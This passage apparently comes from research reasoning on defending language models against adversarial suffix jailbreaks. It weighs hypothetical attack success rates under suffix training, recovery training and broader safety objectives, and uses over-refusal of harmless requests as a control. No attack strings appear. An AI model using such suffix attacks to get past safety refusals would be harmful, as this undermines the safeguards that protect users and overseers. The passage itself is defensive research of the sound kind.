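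A stronger safety objective or a wider range of formats lowers the success rate of new suffixes little more than ordinary refusals do, while training on searched suffixes cuts it to 12%. That would be good evidence that adversarial non-robustness is a separate cause. If a wider range of formats had cut the success rate to 15%, suffixes would be better explained as another kind of unfamiliar input.

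Recovery training also lowers the success rate of suffix attacks from 60% to 24%, while suffix training lowers it to 12%. Testing the two together could show whether they remove the same part of the weakness. If they remove different parts, the reductions should roughly multiply, leaving 60% × (24/60) × (12/60), or about 5%. If recovery training only removes part of what suffix training already removes, the rate would stay near 12%.

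Suppose instead that every repair except constrained fine-tuning cut the success rate of all five attacks on unchanged weights to about 15%, while ordinary refusals still did little. If the models wrongly refused harmless requests equally often, general caution could not explain that result. The attacks might share a cause, or the repairs might all strengthen the same late step before the answer. Measuring the refusal signal in each model before and after repair would help distinguish these explanations.
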